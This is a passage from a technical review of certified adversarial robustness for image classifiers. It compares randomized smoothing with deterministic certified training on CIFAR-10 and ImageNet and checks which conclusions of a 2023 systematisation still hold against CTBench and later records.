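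A fixed seed avoids this kind of selection but not every kind. In CTBench, the main result is higher than the three-seed mean in 23 of the 30 combinations of method and setting. If higher and lower were equally likely, a count at least that high would occur only about once in 400 times. The likely reason is that Mao and colleagues also used the fixed seed while tuning, so they chose hyperparameters that happened to work well with it. The effect is usually only a few tenths of a point, but many of the leads are that small too.

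Mao and colleagues argue that their improvements over earlier papers are significant, in most cases by more than three standard deviations. Certified accuracy improves by that much in 15 of the 30 cases, but in none of the six at 8/255, where four of the means are below the published scores. The comparison is a little unfair to CTBench because it sets CTBench's average against a best of three. The gains at small radii are mostly solid, but at 8/255 retuning gave no clear gain in certified accuracy, except perhaps for STAPS.

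### Smoothing against deterministic training at 8/255

Mao and colleagues conclude that deterministic methods dominate in the ℓ∞ norm. This comparison is a good one to work through in full because the answer differs between the two usual CIFAR-10 radii.

At 8/255, the best smoothed classifier in the test by Li and colleagues certified 25.4% of 500 images, with a margin of ±3.8 points. MTL-IBP certified 35.41% of 10,000 images in CTBench. The gap is 10 points, with a margin of ±3.9, so sampling error can't explain it.

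Results from Salman and colleagues on the full test set confirm this. A smoothed classifier needs a certified ℓ2 radius of about 1.74 to cover 8/255. Their best networks certify 25% of images at 1.75 and 30% at 1.5, so they certify between 25% and 30% at 1.74. Even 30% would be five points below MTL-IBP, even though some of these smoothed classifiers had extra training data and MTL-IBP had none.

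Smoothing's certified accuracy may be limited by its proof rather than its networks. Li and colleagues tested a tighter proof that also uses the votes under a second noise distribution. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 6/255, the largest they tested, it raised certified accuracy from 20.3% to 22.0% for one network and from 6.1% to 8.1% for another. Gains of about two points are useful but wouldn't close a ten-point gap.

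Even with newer results included, deterministic training is clearly ahead of smoothing at 8/255. AD-CERT reached 35.84% in 2026, and SortNet's older result is higher, at 40.39%. For smoothing, the CAT-RS network in the 2025 comparison by Sun and colleagues certifies 20.6% at ℓ2 radius 1.75, though its noise level suits smaller radii.

### Smoothing against deterministic training at 2/255

At 2/255, the scores point in different directions:

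| Source | Type | Certified accuracy | Test images | 95% interval | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | Smoothing | 68.2% | 10,000 | 67.3–69.1% | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Smoothing | 65.0% | 500 | 60.8–69.2% | None listed |
| Mao and colleagues | Deterministic (MTL-IBP) | 64.41% | 10,000 | 63.5–65.3% | No |

CTBench represents smoothing by a lower score, 51.98%, which shows little about how well smoothing can do. The score comes from *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), which proved that a smoothed classifier can adapt to each input, for instance by masking parts of the image, and still be certified. Li and colleagues had already obtained 52.0% just by training on noisy images, and 13 points more with adversarial training, although Mao and colleagues call the 2024 result the state of the art for smoothing in the ℓ∞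 norm. The 51.98% may not even be a score on the ordinary test images, because Lyu and colleagues also designed their own benchmarks based on CIFAR-10 to test adaptation. CTBench's table also lists the same certified accuracy at both radii in the rows for σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25, which may be a copying error.

The 68.2% has the opposite problem, because the network had advantages that MTL-IBP lacked. Its lead of 3.8 points has a margin of ±1.3, so the choice of test images doesn't explain it. But the network also trained on unlabelled images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues measured how much such images can add. They took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, leaving out any close to a test image, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. With the same architecture and training settings, the extra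 images raised the median certified accuracy of three runs from 58.6% to 63.8%. The runs varied by about half a point either way, so the gain of five points is real.

Salman and colleagues don't report their best score without extra images at the required ℓ2 radius of 0.435, but it can be estimated from their other results. Without extra images, their best networks certify 73% at 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, and linear interpolation gives about 62% at 0.435. The same calculation for their networks trained with extra unlabelled images gives 67.4%, close to the reported 68.2%, so the method seems accurate to about one percentage point. Without the extra images, the record holder would probably be slightly behind MTL-IBP.

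Selection may also have raised Salman and colleagues' score. They chose the network with the highest certified accuracy on the test images at this radius from all those in their paper, and their main grid alone has up to 640 combinations of settings. If a hundred of the networks were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest score would be about one point above the average by luck. Tuning on the test images also inflated CTBench's scores, so selection doesn't clearly favour either side.

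The 65.0% from Li and colleagues looks like the fairest comparison, since they list only adversarial training for that network and mention pretraining separately where they used it. But the sample is too small to show whether its 0.6-point lead over MTL-IBP is real. The margin is ±4.3 points, so smoothing could be almost four points behind or almost five ahead.

Deterministic scores have risen since CTBench. AD-CERT reached 65.08% in 2026. The CNN7 that Kaulen trained for the 2026 verifier competition has 66.04%, and a better verifier could raise this to as much as 72.62%. The network's true robust accuracy may therefore already exceed the 68.2% certified for the record smoothed classifier. Smoothing has made less visible progress at this radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports at best 57.02% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 with 10,000 noisy copies, while Salman and colleagues reached 63% in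 2019 with ten times as many.

So neither family dominates at 2/255. Someone who needs the most certificates today, has extra images and can process 100,000 noisy copies per certificate should choose smoothing, which leads by about two points. It is still unclear which approach is better with the same training data.

The obvious next experiment is to train MTL-IBP on the same unlabelled images as the smoothed classifier, using several seeds and settings chosen on held-out training images. Salman and colleagues have published their certification logs, so the two methods should be comparable image by image. In CTBench, one MTL-IBP network at this radius took about ten hours to train and 75 hours to verify on a single graphics card. Three seeds would take about 255 hours, plus tuning and any longer training needed for the extra images.

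## Which conclusions of the 2023 systematisation have held

Li and colleagues had already concluded in their SoK that smoothing is weak at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. This conclusion rests on a theorem, so it still holds wherever the theorem's assumptions do, but later methods can avoid those assumptions. The SoK also reports patterns found in experiments, which may not hold for newer methods, and record results, which later work can surpass.

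### The hardness of complete verification

Li and colleagues cite proofs that complete verification of feed-forward ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no program can settle every such network, image and radius in time polynomial in the network's size. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a small fixed fraction of the true robust radius, such as a hundredth, on every network.

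Both results concern worst-case networks, such as those in the verifier competition that encode logical formulas. Researchers avoided these cases by choosing networks that are easier to verify. For example, α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of the test images unresolved on Kaulen's CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which was trained with MTL-IBP.

Li and colleagues also hoped for verifiers that would depend less on how a network was trained. This hasn't happened for adversarially trained networks of that size, for which Mao and colleagues still report certified accuracies of approximately zero. The theorem doesn't show that these networks are hard to verify, so a better verifier for them remains possible.

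### The limit on relaxing one ReLU at a time

Another theorem is that no verifier that encloses each ReLU separately with linear bounds can give a tighter result than a linear program over the tightest such enclosure. This holds when both start from the same bounds on the hidden units and the same set of allowed inputs.

On the toy network 2 + z₁ − z₂, this limit leaves the lower bound at 1, although the output is always 2. Branch-and-bound avoids the limit, and so does bounding the two units together, which takes into account that z₁ = z₂. Leading verifiers now use both methods. Ladner and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as combining branch-and-bound with cutting planes, extra constraints that can link several units.

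Certified training also makes the limit matter less. *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, the SoK's benchmark page, gives the average radius each verifier certified on the 50-neuron CIFAR-10 networks. The complete verifier MILP certified an average radius 42% larger than the linear program LP-Full did after adversarial training at 8/255, but only 4% larger after CROWN-IBP training.

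The same page has a result that seems to contradict the theorem. On the 50-neuron MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP for radius 0.1, IBP certified 68% of images and LP-Full only 46%. LP-Full averaged 0.35 seconds per image over 88 images, or about 31 seconds in total, so time doesn't explain the gap. The theorem holds whenever its conditions are met, so the two programs must have violated one of them.

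I suspect LP-Full didn't use the fact that pixel values can't fall below 0. Most MNIST pixels are black and can only get brighter, so ignoring this nearly doubles the range of each one. On CIFAR-10, where fewer pixels are at either end of the scale, IBP and LP-Full both certified 27% on the corresponding network at 8/255. Whatever the cause, this version of LP-Full might not have matched IBP on the larger networks even with more time, although the theorem alone would suggest that it would.

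### The dimension barrier for smoothing

The third theorem applies to smoothing methods that use only the class probabilities under noise. For Gaussian noise, no proof based on p_A alone can certify an ℓ∞ radius above R/√d. Changing every pixel value by slightly more than that moves the image further than R in ℓ2 distance, and at that distance the smoothed prediction changes for some base classifier with the same p_A. Li and colleagues cite papers that establish similar limits for other noise distributions.

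On ImageNet, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. That much noise would make it hard to recognise anything in the image. In the SoK's test, no smoothed classifier certified any ImageNet image at that radius.

A method can avoid the theorem's limit by collecting more information. In the SoK, a proof that also uses votes under a second noise distribution helped more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and raised certified accuracy at 12/255 from 50.7% to 60.0% for one network. But the online leaderboard still lists no ℓ∞ results on ImageNet from after 2019. Deterministic methods avoid the limit entirely because they work from the network's weights.

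### Matching the verifier to the training

The SoK's advice to certify a network with the verifier it was trained for needs amending. In the verifier experiment by Mao and colleagues, MN-BaB gave a higher certified accuracy than IBP or CROWN-IBP on all six networks, including the one trained with IBP.

The training method still determines how much certified accuracy is lost by using a verifier that needs little compute. Using IBP alone lowers certified accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on the IBP-trained network and by almost 64 on the MTL-IBP one. A better version of the rule is that the training method determines which adequate verifier needs the least compute.

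The original rule still seems right between families. Li and colleagues explain that networks trained for smoothing tend to have many ReLUs whose sign can change within the radius, which makes linear bounds loose. Networks trained for linear bounds haven't learned to classify noisy images.

### Whether the loosest bound trains best

Li and colleagues find it intriguing that training with a tighter relaxation may not give a more certifiable network, while IBP, the loosest relaxation, can achieve almost the highest certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP is a good test of this because it adds a tighter bound to IBP. The table shows CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy minus IBP's, in percentage points.

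| Setting | CROWN-IBP's own paper | Literature before CTBench | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | – | −0.19 | −0.05 | – |
| MNIST 0.3 | +1.53 | −0.12 | +0.10 | – |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | +9.85 | +1.12 | +1.12 | +4.95 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | – | −1.59 | −2.69 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet 1/255 | – | +0.06 | +2.32 | +0.60 |

The first column comes from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP's lead over IBP at 2/255 shrank from almost ten points to about one when other researchers found a better way to initialise and regularise IBP training, which raised IBP from 44.12% to 52.85%. CROWN-IBP's score did not change. The lead grew again when Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods more thoroughly.

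Training with the loosest bound, IBP, doesn't always give the best results. CROWN-IBP is ahead at the small radii on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and IBP is clearly ahead only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Part of IBP's lead there probably comes from the use of loss fusion in CROWN-IBP, since Kaulen and colleagues trained CROWN-IBP without it and came within a point of CTBench's IBP score.

The SoK's wording was more cautious than the slogan and has held up better. The strongest methods in CTBench still use intervals as their only sound bound. Li and colleagues suggested that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and therefore harder to minimise, and Mao and colleagues give much the same explanation.

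The SoK is too optimistic about the certified accuracy that interval training can reach. It cites a theorem that some network can approximate any continuous function with interval bounds as precise as desired, and infers that certified accuracy could match standard accuracy with effective training. But the theorem only shows that such a network exists, not that it is small enough to use or that training would find it. On CIFAR-10, CNN7 reaches 91.27% natural accuracy with ordinary training, but 55.99% certified accuracy at 2/255 with IBP training.

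### Records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares the best scores in the SoK's printed leaderboard, which stops in August 2022, with the best later ones reported above.

| Setting | Type | August 2022 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Deterministic | 40.06% | 41.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Deterministic | 60.5% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Smoothing | 68.2% | None higher |
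| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | Deterministic | 59.16% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | Deterministic | None | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | Smoothing | 45% | 67.0% |

The record of 40.06% has barely changed, and the later score needed generated images. Li and colleagues complained that the record was far below the accuracy of 65% or more that other networks keep under strong attacks, and it still is.

The 2023 systematisation was right that researchers had not yet fully explored the potential of Lipschitz networks in the ℓ2 norm. The rise to 81.7% is the largest on CIFAR-10 in the table, although the network with that score also trained on generated images. The starting point for the rise is slightly too low, because the printed leaderboard omits a score of 62.96% from an April 2022 conference paper, which the online edition lists.

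The conclusion that only smoothing can certify ImageNet models held until 2023, when a LiResNet reached 14.2% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0 with a deterministic proof. LipNeXt has since raised this to 22.4%. Smoothing has also improved and still leads by about 45 points, but it requires far more computation per image.

Some versions of the statement were wrong from the start. An earlier draft of the SoK says that only *probabilistic* approaches give useful ImageNet certificates, but its leaderboard includes a smoothed classifier with a deterministic certified accuracy of 49% at ℓ1 radius 1.0. The SoK also says that smoothing cannot provide nontrivial ℓ∞ certificates on ImageNet, but its leaderboard lists a certified accuracy of 38.2% at radius 1/255.

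### The charge that the SoK is outdated

Mao and colleagues call the SoK's benchmark outdated and say that it gives little insight into current methods. As evidence, they cite its best certified accuracies of 89% on MNIST at 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where recent methods exceed 93% and 62%. The same SoK contains much higher scores:

| | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SoK, deterministic test | 89% | 51% |
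| SoK, smoothing test | – | 65.0% |
| SoK, leaderboard (deterministic) | 93.20% | 60.5% |
| SoK, leaderboard (any type) | 93.20% | 68.2% |
| CROWN-IBP's own paper | 92.98% | 53.97% |

The 89% and 51% do not contradict the leaderboard. They are the highest results in the deterministic test, where CROWN-IBP was the only certified training method. That test compares verifiers on given networks, whereas the leaderboard shows the highest scores researchers had reached by any means.

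The CROWN-IBP paper is the fairest check on the rerun. Its scores are four and three points higher than the rerun's, but the rerun used only 100 images, which gives margins of error of about ±6 and ±10 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. A better verifier couldn't have closed the gap to 62%, because attacks on the two networks that scored 51% left only 53% and 54% of the sampled images correctly classified, and no sound verifier could have certified more than that.

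I think Mao and colleagues chose the wrong evidence. The 51% isn't the best score at that radius in the SoK's benchmark, where a smoothed classifier scores 65.0%. The deterministic leaderboard scores of 93.20% and 60.5% were also close to the "recent" figures of 93% and 62%.

The 2023 systematisation's criticism still holds for training methods. The deterministic test predates SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP, and even when it was new, nobody could use it to choose between certified training methods.

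The test's 17 verifiers also did not include α,β-CROWN, which the SoK names as the winner of the 2021 and 2022 competitions. The finding that complete verifiers are too slow for larger networks therefore comes from MILP and AI2, which were no longer the best available.

### The practical recommendations

The SoK recommends complete verifiers for small networks and simple tasks such as aircraft control, and this advice has held. In the 2026 competition run by Ladner and colleagues, three tools solved all 186 aircraft collision-avoidance instances.

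The 2023 systematisation recommends linear relaxations for networks too large for complete verifiers. That is now poor advice for many networks produced by certified training, because complete verifiers can handle them. For CTBench's MTL-IBP network at 2/255, using only the CROWN-IBP verifier would give a certified accuracy of 23.31% instead of 64.41%. Fast bounds are still worth computing first, as Mao and colleagues do, so that the slow verifier runs only on the remaining images.

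The advice against semidefinite programming still stands, since it took hours per image even in the 2026 comparison by Maleki and colleagues.

Whether the recommendation to use smoothing for ℓ2 certificates still holds depends on the radius and the dataset. Smoothing is still the obvious choice on ImageNet for anyone with enough computing power. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt is about level with smoothing and needs far less computation, so I would try LipNeXt first. At radius 1.0, smoothing is still ahead on the online leaderboard, at 40% compared with 35.1% for the best Lipschitz network.
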